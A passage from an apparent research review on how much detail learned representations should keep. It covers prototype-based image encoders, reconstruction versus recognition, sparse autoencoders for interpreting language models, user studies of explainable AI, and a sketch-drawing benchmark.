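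Dalla Riva proves that a code has no loss exactly when it separates every pair of states that the mix of tasks distinguishes. If there are too few percepts for that, the best code is the grouping with the lowest total loss. Adding tasks can increase the number of distinctions a lossless code needs but never reduce it. He calls a lossless code "ecologically veridical". Such a code is faithful relative to a set of tasks, so states that no task distinguishes can still look identical.

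He also proves that, in an idealised version of evolution, selection leads to the best code that mutations can reach, which may not be the best one possible. In simulations, Dalla Riva gave agents 11 percepts for 11 states, enough to tell every state apart, and compared six mixes of tasks. In the mix that separated the states most clearly, about 65% of agents ended up with a fully veridical code. In the next clearest, about 15% did. Almost none did in the other four, because some confusions harmed agents so little that selection couldn't remove them as fast as mutation introduced them.

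The most veridical population also had the highest average loss. Its few flawed codes made mistakes that caused large losses, while the flawed codes in other populations made mistakes that caused small ones. Low loss on the tasks was a poor guide to fidelity in these simulations, just as Balestriero and LeCun found low reconstruction error to be a poor guide to usefulness.

Even a single need can require more than a payoff code if the animal can act on it. Dalla Riva reports an objection to Hoffman's theory based on the body's need to keep things like salt in balance. An animal that senses only that its salt level is bad can't tell whether to look for salt or water, because too little and too much salt have the same payoff but call for opposite actions.

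### The price of a bit

Mark and colleagues penalized agents for using information and gave them a single payoff curve, while Berke and colleagues used many curves and no penalty. Neither study varied both the penalty and the number of curves, but the berry example suggests what would happen if one did.

Suppose we subtract a fixed penalty, in percentage points, from a code's accuracy for each bit it stores. With three questions, the best one-bit code is 75% accurate and the three-bit code is 100% accurate. The two extra bits add 25 points of accuracy, so they are worth storing only if the penalty is below 12.5 points per bit. Between 12.5 and 25 points, it is best to store only the majority value, and above 25 points it is best to store nothing. Storing two bits is never best, whatever the penalty. If edibility is the only question, the spot is worth storing at any penalty below 50 points,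 but the other features are not worth storing even at a tiny penalty.

It is therefore better to keep detail when a code has to serve many different purposes and encoding information takes few resources, and to discard it when the purpose is narrow or encoding takes many. The same person can need to do both. Their vision has to serve every goal they will have that day, while their construal of a maze has to serve only one route and can be thrown away afterwards. It would make sense for vision to deliver much more detail than the plan uses, which fits the amount of unneeded detail that people kept in the memory experiments.

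## Training experiments: codes that reconstruct and codes that work

The berry calculations assumed that someone knows which questions a code will be used to answer. Peng and colleagues wanted to train image encoders without knowing this, so they made a series from fine to coarse. Their method builds on the information bottleneck, but uses a different penalty and takes its codes from a finite set of prototypes.

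### From an image to a prototype

A neural network first turns the image into a list of 32 numbers, *h*. The encoder also has a codebook of 1,000 prototypes (2,000 for the largest dataset). Each prototype is another list of 32 numbers, which training adjusts as well. The encoder replaces *h* with one of these prototypes, chosen at random but with closer ones more likely:

P(ζⱼ | *h*) = exp(−‖*h* − ζⱼ‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖*h* − ζₖ‖²)

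Here ζⱼ is prototype *j*, and ‖*h* − ζⱼ‖² is its squared distance from *h*. Suppose three prototypes lie at squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 4, and all the others are too far away to matter. The encoder then picks them with probabilities of 61%, 37% and 2%.

The decoder has to rebuild the image from the chosen prototype alone, and a predictor has to name the image's class from it. Training adjusts all the parts together to maximise:

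λ_U · utility − λ_I · reconstruction error − λ_H · entropy − clustering loss

- **Utility** is higher the more probability the predictor gives to the right class.
- **Reconstruction error** is the squared difference between the input and the decoder's version of it.
- **Entropy** is the uncertainty about which prototype the encoder will pick for a given image. It is 1.07 bits in the example above, and would fall to 0.61 bits if the squared distances were 0.1, 2 and 5.
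- **Clustering loss** pulls the chosen prototype towards *h*, and *h* towards the prototype a quarter as strongly.

Peng and colleagues kept λ_U and λ_I at 10 throughout. They trained each encoder until it classified images well, then raised λ_H in small steps until the codes carried no information, saving encoders along the way.

On FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes, the early encoders used many prototypes, including separate ones for two types of handbag. As the penalty rose, prototypes merged. At one stage T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses shared one prototype, and by the end every picture had the same one. Accuracy on the ten classes fell from about 90% to 10%, the same as random guessing.

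This merging probably happens because similar images have prototypes that lie close together, which makes the choice between them uncertain. Using one prototype for both images removes the uncertainty. The formula doesn't require merging, because an encoder that gave each class its own prototype with complete certainty would also have zero entropy.

The researchers also tried penalising complexity directly. For a single image, this penalty is log C − H, where C is the number of prototypes and H is the entropy, so reducing the penalty raises the entropy. An older architecture trained with a complexity penalty kept using many prototypes but chose among them more and more randomly, and the decoded prototypes became blurry.

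The finding that people favour function over likeness inspired the method, but the objective gives reconstruction and utility the same weight. In practice, the classes do seem to matter more than reconstruction. FashionMNIST accuracy on the new task peaked at a reconstruction error of about 0.055, which lowers the objective by only 0.55 after weighting, if training used the same error measure as the plots. Guessing among ten classes would lower it by 23. But this imbalance comes from the labels and weights the researchers chose, and nothing in the formula makes the encoder favour function more as the entropy penalty rises.

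### One labelled example per class

To test the encoders, Peng and colleagues froze them and trained new predictors on a different task with very few labelled images. For FashionMNIST, the task was to sort clothes into tops, shoes and everything else. With one labelled example of each group, accuracy rose to about 70% as the codes became coarser and reconstruction got worse, then fell as they became coarser still. The older discrete architecture peaked at 55%, and a β-VAE, which uses continuous codes instead of prototypes, peaked at 40%. Always answering "top" would also score 40% if the ten classes were equally common in the test, because four of them are tops.

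An idealised example shows why coarser codes can help. Suppose an encoder has one prototype for each of the ten classes. Three labelled images, one per group, show which group three of the prototypes belong to. A predictor that guesses at random for the other seven will be right about 53% of the time overall. With the same three images, an encoder with one prototype per group would allow 100% accuracy, and an encoder with a single prototype would allow 40% at best. With 50 labelled images per group, nearly every class would appear, so the ten-prototype encoder would also reach 100%.

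The real results mostly followed this pattern. CIFAR100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and iNaturalist contains wildlife photographs of 1,010 species. With one example per class, accuracy rose and then fell on both tasks, which were telling living from non-living things in CIFAR100, where accuracy again peaked at about 70%, and telling plants, animals and fungi apart in iNaturalist. With 50 examples per class, coarse codes no longer had much advantage on either task, and on FashionMNIST the finest encoders came close to the best accuracy.

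When the researchers sorted CIFAR100 into 20 groups, accuracy only fell as the codes got coarser and reconstruction got worse, from a best of about 38% with one example per group. Peng and colleagues point out that some of these groups are hard to tell apart by looking, since two of them are kinds of vehicle. Merging similar images therefore wouldn't produce the groups the task needed. On the full set of 1,010 species, the β-VAE overtook the new method once there were enough labelled examples, because its codes kept distinctions that the prototypes had lost.

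Accuracy seems to depend much more on the number of prototypes, and whether they match the groups, than on reconstruction error. Both penalties made reconstruction worse, but the same architecture reached 38% accuracy on the 20 groups with the entropy penalty and only about 14% with the complexity penalty, so worse reconstruction doesn't explain the improvement. In the older architecture, encoders trained with an entropy penalty used different numbers of prototypes and performed differently on the new task, even when their reconstruction error was the same.

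On CIFAR100 and iNaturalist, the decoder reconstructed 512 features that ResNet18, a network already trained to recognise objects, had extracted from each photograph, rather than the pixels. Only the FashionMNIST results therefore show how closely the reconstructions look like the original images. The statistical tests for rising accuracy cover only the part of each curve before the peak. If the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the curves, the p-values are too low.

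Choosing the level might not require a person. Peng and colleagues held back some of the labelled images and picked the encoder that did best on them. With two images per clothing group, one for training and one for checking, the chosen encoder scored 73%, while the best encoder trained on both images scored over 80%. They conclude that automatic selection works poorly with so little data. But 73% about matches the best result from one training image, so most of the loss may come from holding back half the data. Choosing an encoder this way and then retraining on both images might close much of the gap.

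### What the pre-training labels leave out

The method assumes that the pre-training labels contain everything in the image that the new task needs:

I(X; Y_new) = I(Y_old; Y_new)

X is the image, Y_old is its original label and Y_new is its label in the new task. The assumption holds whenever each new group is a combination of old classes, as it was in all of these experiments. It also holds if the original task is to reconstruct the whole input, because the target then contains all the information in the image.

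It can fail even for the birdwatcher's child who sorts birds into red and yellow. Male northern cardinals are red and females are mostly brown, so the species label doesn't determine the colour. An encoder trained only on species could discard this difference. The reconstruction term somewhat favours keeping the colour, at least until the entropy penalty becomes too strong.

### When rebuilding pixels helps

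Balestriero and LeCun tested directly whether the detail that matters most for reconstruction also matters for recognition. They ranked the patterns of variation in a set of small photographs from strongest to weakest. A network that saw only the strongest patterns, which held 90% of the pixel variance, classified 45% of test images correctly. With only the weakest patterns, which held 20% of the variance, it reached 55%. (The two sets overlapped slightly.)

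They also found that autoencoders learn the strong patterns first and the weak ones far more slowly, so a rebuilt image can look good long before the code is useful for recognition. But reconstruction and classification don't always conflict. Among their networks with equal reconstruction error, the more accurate had also been trained to classify, which doesn't harm reconstruction if the autoencoder has enough capacity. For pictures without a background, the two aims needed much the same information even when the code was short. The only pixel-based test by Peng and colleagues used FashionMNIST, which shows clothes on a plain background, so the two aims probably conflict relatively little in that test.

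Hiding part of an image can make reconstruction more useful. A masked autoencoder sees only some patches of an image and has to fill in the rest, which it can't do well by copying. Balestriero and LeCun showed mathematically, for linear networks, that masking can bring reconstruction closer to recognition, whereas adding Gaussian noise can't. The right amount of masking depended on the dataset, and for images of handwritten digits most forms of masking were harmful.

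The main alternative is to avoid rebuilding pixels. Joint-embedding methods alter an image in two ways, for example by changing its colours, and train the network to give both versions similar codes. The choice of alterations determines which differences the network learns to ignore. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, worked out when each approach is preferable in linear models. Reconstruction is better when the irrelevant variation is weak, because it works with less carefully chosen alterations, while joint embedding is better when that variation is strong. With either method, more data can't make up for badly chosen alterations, although it can when training uses labels.

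Since then, the case against training models to reconstruct pixels has weakened. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, suggest that the original masked autoencoder did badly partly because its decoder was too small, so the last layers of the encoder had to help rebuild pixels. The most useful features appeared as early as the 20th of the encoder's 32 layers. They gave their model, Pixio, a deeper decoder, hid larger blocks of each image and trained it on two billion images. Pixio's typical error in estimating the depth of indoor scenes was 0.268, compared with 0.465 for the original masked autoencoder and 0.320 for DINOv3, a leading joint-embedding network with a third more parameters. Pixio also did better at reconstructing scenes in 3D and matched or beat DINOv3 on most segmentation tests.

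These tasks, like Hemmati and colleagues' astronomical task, depend on exact shapes and positions. Yang and colleagues mostly left out image classification, where Balestriero and LeCun had found the conflict, so the two sets of results are compatible. Pixio still shows that a network can learn very useful codes from pixels alone if the reconstruction task is hard enough.

Codes for video can also reconstruct equally well but differ in usefulness. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared codes for networks that predict how a video continues. At equal reconstruction quality, training the codes to be predictable from earlier ones improved a score for the realism of predicted frames from 9.4 to 8.3 (lower is better), but made little difference to a similar score for whole videos. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) adds that classification is a narrow test, because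 a code can be good for classifying and poor for forecasting or planning.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Researchers also use autoencoders to study other neural networks. The input is then a network's activations, the numbers that one of its layers computes, instead of an image. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few simpler parts.

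The idea has roots in research on vision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that neuroscientists in the 1990s broke natural images down into small sets of basic patterns and found that the patterns resembled those that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

The autoencoders described so far compress by making the code shorter. A sparse autoencoder uses a much longer code in which nearly all entries are zero. The decoder holds a dictionary of directions, one for each entry, and rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions whose entries are not zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the entries by the neutral name "latents" because researchers still have to show that these entries match anything the network uses.

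The standard training loss, which should be as low as possible, is:

L = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*zᵢ*|

Here *x* denotes the original activations, *x̂* the reconstructed ones and *zᵢ* the latents. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises large or numerous latents.

Suppose a layer has two activations, 3 and 4, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three times the first direction plus four times the second rebuilds the activations exactly, and so does five times the third. The loss includes a penalty on the sum of the latents, which is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the loss is lower for the version with a single latent. Researchers hope that a latent like this corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as legal language. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents.

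### Preserving the output instead

The standard loss has the same weakness as pixel error, because it penalizes a change in the activations according to its size, not its effect on what the network does next. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, proposed training on the network's output instead. They put the rebuilt activations back into the network, ran the remaining layers unchanged, and compared the resulting predictions with the original ones. Their loss replaces reconstruction error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

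They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 46,080 directions. The table compares three versions that harmed the model's predictions by a similar amount:

| What training preserves | Latents active at once | Latents in use overall | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at one layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
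| Output and activations at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training on the output alone cut the number of active latents by 60%. But the activations in later layers were much further from the originals, so the network may have reached the same answers through different computations. Training from different random starting values also produced quite different latents. Adding reconstruction at the later layers mostly fixed these problems while keeping much of the reduction in active latents. Reconstruction is useful here because many codes can produce the right output, but only some reflect how the network normally produces it.

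Braun and colleagues concluded that standard sparse autoencoders learn a lot about the data that isn't important to the network. Later results suggest this problem is easier to fix than their conclusion implies. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained autoencoders in the standard way and added the output loss only for the last 25 million tokens (pieces of text), or 0.5% to 10% of a typical run. This removed 20–50% of the prediction loss that the autoencoders add. It usually matched or beat training on both losses throughout, but did worse when only 20 latents could be active. If a short adjustment is enough, standard training had probably already found mostly useful directions. The adjusted autoencoders did better on some tests of how well latents match known concepts and worse on others.

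Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right parts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found mainly the common directions, since missing a rare one adds little to the average error. When all the directions were equally common, one design recovered nearly all of them and the other three almost none.

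With real language models, nobody has a list of the true directions, so researchers check whether separate runs find the same ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token autoencoder, but only 2% of the latents closely matched. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. As with pixels, reconstruction error levels off long before the code stops changing.

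The dictionary that reconstructs best isn't always the best one for changing a network's behaviour either. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) found that, in a model of astronomical images, the dictionary most effective at changing behaviour left 6.7% of the variance unexplained, which was worse than average. The best reconstructor left 2.3%.

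### Useful to the network or to a person?

Braun and colleagues use "functionally important" to mean important for explaining the network's own behaviour. A latent can have a large effect on the output without making sense to anyone looking at it, or be perfectly understandable but have no effect when changed.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and concludes that researchers need separate tests for whether a latent has a clear meaning, whether the network uses it, and whether it helps with a task. Whether it helps depends on who is using it and for what. Information about a text's language helps someone who wants a model to answer in French, but hinders someone searching for documents on the same subject in any language. Even for controlling the output language, a method based on a sparse autoencoder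 scored 42.3 on one benchmark, while a simpler method that used the activations directly scored 84.5. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

Peng and colleagues' accuracy figures also measure usefulness to a network, because the predictor that sorted the clothes was a network. A coarse code can help that predictor without making sense to the person who has to choose the code, so they ran a separate user study.

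Braun and colleagues used language models to estimate how well people could understand their latents. One model wrote a description of each latent from examples, and another used the description to predict when the latent would be active. By this measure, training on outputs and later layers made the latents no harder to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar automated test on dictionaries whose directions had to stay fairly close to random starting values. These scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The directions could still move by up to 37 degrees, so they weren't entirely random, but a test that barely separates these dictionaries from fully trained ones is a poor guide to which a person would find more helpful.

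## User studies: can people inspect learned codes and pick the right one?

Peng and colleagues tested whether people can choose the right code for a task. They recruited 80 people online, split them into four groups of 20, and described a computer program that was good at sorting clothes into the ten FashionMNIST classes. For each of three questions, each person then read about another way to group the clothes and picked which of four versions of an encoder suited it best.

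The versions came from different points in training: near the start, at the lowest reconstruction error, after the codes had become coarser, and at the end, when the codes had lost nearly all their information. Two groups of people saw each version's prototypes as pictures, while two others saw only a plot of reconstruction error. In each pair, one group judged the new encoder and the other the older discrete architecture.

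| What people saw | Right: tops, shoes, other | Right: all ten classes | Right: three odd groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| New encoder, prototypes | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| New encoder, error curve | 10% | 70% | 85% |
| Older encoder, prototypes | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Older encoder, error curve | 10% | 80% | 85% |

The odd groups mixed items from different ordinary categories. One contained pullovers, dresses and sneakers. The most detailed version was the right answer for these groups and for the ten classes. A coarser version was right only for the question about tops, shoes and other clothes.

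On that question, 11 of the 20 people who saw the new encoder's prototypes chose correctly, compared with 2 of the 20 who saw its error curve (p < 0.01). Guessing would give about 5 correct answers. The error curve seems to have misled people, who often chose the version with the lowest error. Across both groups that saw error curves, 4 of 40 people chose correctly, compared with about 10 expected from guessing. A tool that shows only reconstruction error therefore steers people towards the most detailed code, whatever the task.

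Pictures helped only with the new encoder. The older architecture's prototypes gave no reliable advantage over guessing, probably because they blur instead of merging. The blur makes it hard to see which classes the encoder still distinguishes.

### What the clothing study leaves open

Some of the 20 people who saw the new encoder's prototypes must have looked at what the prototypes showed. Eleven chose correctly for tops and shoes and 18 for the odd groups, so at least nine were right about both. They could not have done this by always choosing the most detailed version, which is wrong for tops and shoes, or by always choosing the fewest prototypes that would cover the number of groups, which is wrong for the odd groups.

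The instructions helped participants a lot by telling them to look for the fewest representations that could still distinguish the categories, and two worked examples explained the answers. The study shows that people can apply this rule to pictures, but it doesn't show that they would know how much detail a network needs if they weren't given the rule. People who saw the error curve couldn't apply the rule, because the curve doesn't show how many prototypes there are. A fairer comparison would have given them that number, or each version's accuracy on a few labelled images.

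The result is also imprecise. With 20 people, a score of 55% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to three quarters. (The published standard error of 6 percentage points appears to be a mistake, since the usual formula gives 11.)

Participants never used the encoder they chose, and nobody told them whether they were right. Peng and colleagues counted every choice except the best one as wrong, without reporting how much each wrong choice would reduce accuracy. They also didn't compare people's choices with those of their automatic method.

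The pictures were also unusually easy to read. A FashionMNIST prototype decodes into a recognisable piece of clothing, but for wildlife photographs the researchers had to use the nearest training image to represent each prototype. One coarse wildlife encoder had only two prototypes, roughly plants and animals, and the picture for one of them was a bird in its nest. A viewer couldn't tell from that picture alone whether the prototype stood for one species, all birds or all animals. Peng and colleagues warn that someone still has to check whether the codes match the concepts people want.

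### Would people notice too much detail?

Peng and colleagues told people to prefer fewer prototypes. Two experiments on railway safety suggest that people don't assume by themselves that fewer is better. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Müller (2025) showed 33 people photographs of pedestrians near railway tracks. Each photograph came with a verdict on whether the situation was dangerous and five image snippets showing what had been recognised in it. Müller presented the verdicts and snippets as an AI system's output but had prepared everything by hand.

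If the photograph showed someone walking on the tracks, a precise set of snippets showed five people walking on tracks. A more general set showed people doing various things on tracks, as if the system treated being on the tracks as what matters. A third set consistently showed the wrong action, such as standing on the tracks. Participants rated how well the system had done its job from 0 to 100.

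Precise sets scored 62.8 on average, general sets 54.8, and sets with the wrong action 56.6. People therefore rated useful generalisations no higher than consistent mistakes. They gave much lower scores (39.9) to sets where the action was right but the position relative to the tracks varied, so they did notice errors in the feature that mattered most.

A person's action can affect how dangerous a situation is, so it is an imperfect example of useless detail. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) instead varied the background, which had no bearing on danger in the study's photographs. If every snippet has the same background as the photograph, the system may be relying on the background and may fail elsewhere. An instruction video warned all 59 participants that too much similarity raises this kind of doubt.

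The warning made little apparent difference. Ratings averaged 55.0 with matching backgrounds and 53.6 with varied ones, which is not a reliable difference. Forty people had no clear preference, 14 preferred matching backgrounds, and five preferred varied ones. When the snippets varied in how far people were from the tracks, participants gave higher ratings if the backgrounds matched.

Participants rated one explanation at a time and might have been more critical if they had compared a detailed code with a coarse one side by side. Still, someone choosing a code may see irrelevant detail as harmless or even as a sign of quality. A tool for choosing codes should show the drawbacks of extra detail, such as how many more labelled images the detailed code would need.

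### How much detail helps?

Tucker and Shah, who worked on the clothing study, also measured how much effort users need to process detail. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) used simplified maps to explain scoring rules. In one task, people had to plan the most valuable route across a 5-by-5 grid in which each square was worth between −1 and +1 points.

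The researchers used the information bottleneck to divide the squares into one to eight regions and showed them as a heat map. Some maps grouped squares by their points, while others grouped them by row or column, so they could carry just as much information but reveal less about the points. After seeing a map, people ranked a set of features by value, planned a route, and rated their mental effort on a standard questionnaire. A second task used colours instead of squares. Each task had 45 participants after exclusions.

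In the table, "map error" means how badly the map predicts the points, and "complexity" is the information it carries, in bits.

| Scoring rule | Map error and correct ranking | Map error and route quality | Complexity and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, points fall with distance from one square | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not reliable) |
| Grid, random points | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, points change smoothly | −0.47 | Not reliable | 0.24 (not reliable) |
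| Colours, points change in jumps | −0.40 | Not reliable | 0.18 (not reliable) |

People understood the scoring rule better when the map predicted the points more accurately. More complex maps also took more effort. The link between complexity and effort was reliable for only one of the four individual rules, but it was reliable for both tasks when the researchers combined the results within each task. Extra detail therefore adds effort, and it helps only if it concerns the right thing, as with the spot and the skin of the berries.

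In the colour task, an accurate map didn't reliably help people plan a better route. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that guessing worked too often. They also note that the colour map was separate from the grid where people planned, while in the first task the map covered the grid. People had to take the extra step of translating the colours into a route. This is a reason to show a code next to the images it describes, or on top of them, rather than on a separate screen.

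The right level of detail can also change within minutes. In *Generating Instructions at Different Levels of Abstraction*, Köhn, Wichlacz and colleagues (2020) tested a system that told people how to build a bridge or a house in the video game Minecraft. Some people got instructions for every block. Others got high-level instructions such as "build a railing". A third group got a version the researchers call teaching, which explained each kind of part block by block the first time and then referred to it by name. Each of the six combinations of structure and instruction type had 20 to 25 players.

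| Average for completed buildings | Block by block | Teaching | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, total time | 177 s | 173 s | 275 s |
| First railing | 49 s | 44 s | 130 s |
| Second railing | 38 s | 18 s | 13 s |
| Bridge, overall rating (of 5) | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| House, total time | 172 s | 240 s | 244 s |
| Four walls | 97 s | 102 s | 76 s |
| First two rows of the roof | 53 s | 110 s | 155 s |
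| House, overall rating (of 5) | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The bridge had oddly shaped railings, so "build a railing" was nearly useless the first time. Once people had built one, the same words were the fastest instruction. Overall, block-by-block instructions were just as quick as teaching, but people liked them much less.

When building the house, people who got high-level instructions finished the walls fastest, presumably because everyone knows what a wall is. They then lost all the time they had saved when they reached the roof, because the system gave them a correct but very confusing sentence about where to put a row of blocks. A coarse description can fail because it is badly worded, even if the level of detail is right. A coarse prototype with a misleading picture could fail in the same way.

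This study suggests that a user should be able to start with a detailed view and move to a coarser one after learning what its parts contain. People designed the levels in the study, so it doesn't show that learned levels would work as well.

### Can users say what level they want?

People differ in how much detail they say they want in an explanation. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight users tested a system for scoring sleep recordings. Six preferred a medium level of detail, two wanted more, and none wanted a brief explanation. But the clinicians in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) surprised the developers by not asking for detailed explanations. A simple graph of the system's predictions over time served them best.

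What people know is also a poor guide to how much detail they want. *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025), a survey of 58 people, found no relationship between how well they knew an app and how much detail they wanted in explanations of it. In *Less or More* (2025), which tested explanations on very small screens, 24 participants liked the full text for its detail, 30 complained that there was too much of it, and 28 wanted more control over its length. Offering several levels of detail seems safer than having the designer pick one.

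However, preference is a poor substitute for a test of performance. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared several kinds of explanation for predictions about business processes. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the prediction to be different, improved people's performance. But people were more satisfied with rule-based explanations and found them easier to understand.

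More detail may also make no difference. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), people who got explanations as text, or as text with graphics, understood a system's group recommendations no better than people who got none.

### Do prototypes lead to better decisions?

Very few studies have measured whether people can inspect learned codes and pick the right one. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, found only two studies that tested the explanations with people. One of those had two participants, a medical student and a non-expert.

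The other study is much more informative. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The clinicians judged 65 images, first without help, then with a model's estimates, and finally with both the estimates and prototypes. The prototypes were parts of earlier scans that the model had matched to the new one, so an explanation amounted to "this looks like a 30-week fetus from the training data".

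| | Average error | Confidence (of 5) | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 days | 3.18 | 35% |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days | 3.33 | 70% |
| With prototypes as well | 14.3 days | 3.39 | 73% |

The model's estimates clearly helped. Prototypes made clinicians slightly more confident, but the further drop in error wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.6). Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice may have contributed to that drop. But the test treated the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which can make a small improvement harder to detect.

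Individual results also varied widely around the average, and some clinicians did worse with prototypes than without them. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve (r = −0.74 between their helpfulness rating and the change in error). Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some clinicians lost trust because the model's comparisons didn't match how they estimate age themselves.

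Studies outside medicine have had some success. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two groups of 25 people watched an agent drive a simulated racing car, and one group also saw prototypes of the situations behind the agent's actions. The prototypes helped people anticipate when the agent would fail but didn't make them more confident overall. Someone choosing a code similarly needs to predict where it will go wrong.

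Spotting errors isn't always so easy. In *EPIC* (2025), people who saw prototype explanations could recognise an image classifier's correct answers but had trouble identifying its wrong ones. *ProDG* (2026) tested whether people could tell which of two prototype explanations belonged to an image. Participants did well with ImageNet, a collection of varied photographs, but less well with similar-looking bird species. The clothing result may therefore not carry over to the birdwatcher in Peng and colleagues' motivating example.

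### Concepts with names

Named concepts are easier to read than pictures. A concept bottleneck model first predicts features that people have defined, such as "plaque" or "scale" for a skin condition, and then bases its answer on them. The user can change a feature and see whether the answer changes.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested such models with 12 dermatology clinicians and 104 people playing blackjack. Seeing the concepts raised the blackjack players' share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. The combined improvement was only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042).

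Editing the concepts brought no significant further gain. Only 23 of the 52 players who could edit them did so. Seven of the clinicians made 93 edits, 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. These edits often made the concepts more accurate but not the diagnosis, probably because the model weighted the concepts differently than a clinician would. Someone can therefore understand every part of a code and still misjudge how the predictor will use it.

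Clinicians agreed with the model 82% of the time when they made no edits, and with its first answer 66% of the time when they did. The model was right about only 70% of the images in the study. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing helped clinicians judge how much to trust the model, but clinicians may have edited the cases where they already disagreed with it.

When people make better decisions with an AI system's help, the explanation isn't always the reason. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% when people could see the system's suggestion and explanation, but most didn't read every explanation in detail. To find out what the explanation adds, researchers need a comparison group that sees only the suggestion.

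### Designing a tool for choosing codes

*Making Abstraction Concrete* (Min, Hollan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 457 papers on interactive systems and found that most systems still give users a single, fixed abstraction. Some offer a predefined set of levels, and others let users build their own. In the paper's terms, a system "overshoots" if its abstraction is too high-level for the user's needs and "undershoots" if it is too low-level. The review left out purely empirical studies, so it is a good guide to what designers have built but not to what works best.

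The clothing study has four predefined versions of the code, and a user can't make one part coarser without the rest. Someone might want fine distinctions between shirts but only one category for shoes. Some systems in the survey let users choose which attributes to show or hide, and a tool for learned codes could likewise let them split one prototype and merge others. Peng and colleagues hope to develop single models that support several levels of detail.

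Users should also be able to see the original images that a prototype stands for. For example, the FashionMNIST prototype that merged dresses with four kinds of top is a problem for someone sorting clothes into tops, shoes and everything else, because dresses belong in the third group. A single picture of a top wouldn't show that the prototype includes dresses. If clicking on the prototype opened a sample of the images that share it, the user would soon see them.

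Many of the systems that Min and colleagues reviewed let people switch back to the original or see both versions side by side. None of the user studies above compared a tool with and without this option, so the argument for it relies on design practice and examples like the dresses.

Finally, the tool should let people try their choice on the real task. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) tested whether people understood an explanation by having them pick the better model, much as the clothing study did. This is more demanding than asking whether they liked the explanation, but it ends before anyone uses the model. Someone with a few labelled photographs could use prototypes to rule out the codes that are obviously too coarse or too fine, train a predictor on each of the rest, and look at the images it gets wrong. If a predictor keeps labelling dresses as tops, they can go back and choose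 a finer code.

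## Sketch benchmarks: do machines simplify as people do?

Researchers can use sketches to test whether machines can interpret the simplifications people make. This reverses the task of inspecting a learned code, in which a person has to interpret a machine's simplification. Researchers can also have machines draw, and check whether the machines leave out the same things as people.

### Drawing against the clock

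For *SEVA*, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) asked 5,563 people to draw everyday things such as a lion, a banjo or a car. People saw a photograph of each thing with its name and had 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds to draw. They were told to make the drawing recognisable as that kind of thing, and to use the photograph only as a reminder of what such things look like. They made about 90,000 sketches of 128 concepts, using fewer strokes when they had less time.

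Another group of 1,709 people (some of whom had also drawn) then labelled 8,192 of the sketches. They typed a guess, chose from a list of 1,854 possible labels, and could add up to four more guesses if they were unsure. The researchers pooled all the answers for each concept and time limit, such as the 16 lions that people drew in four seconds, and calculated three measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of answers that give the right label.
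- **Entropy** here measures how widely the answers spread, and is zero if everyone gives the same label, right or wrong.
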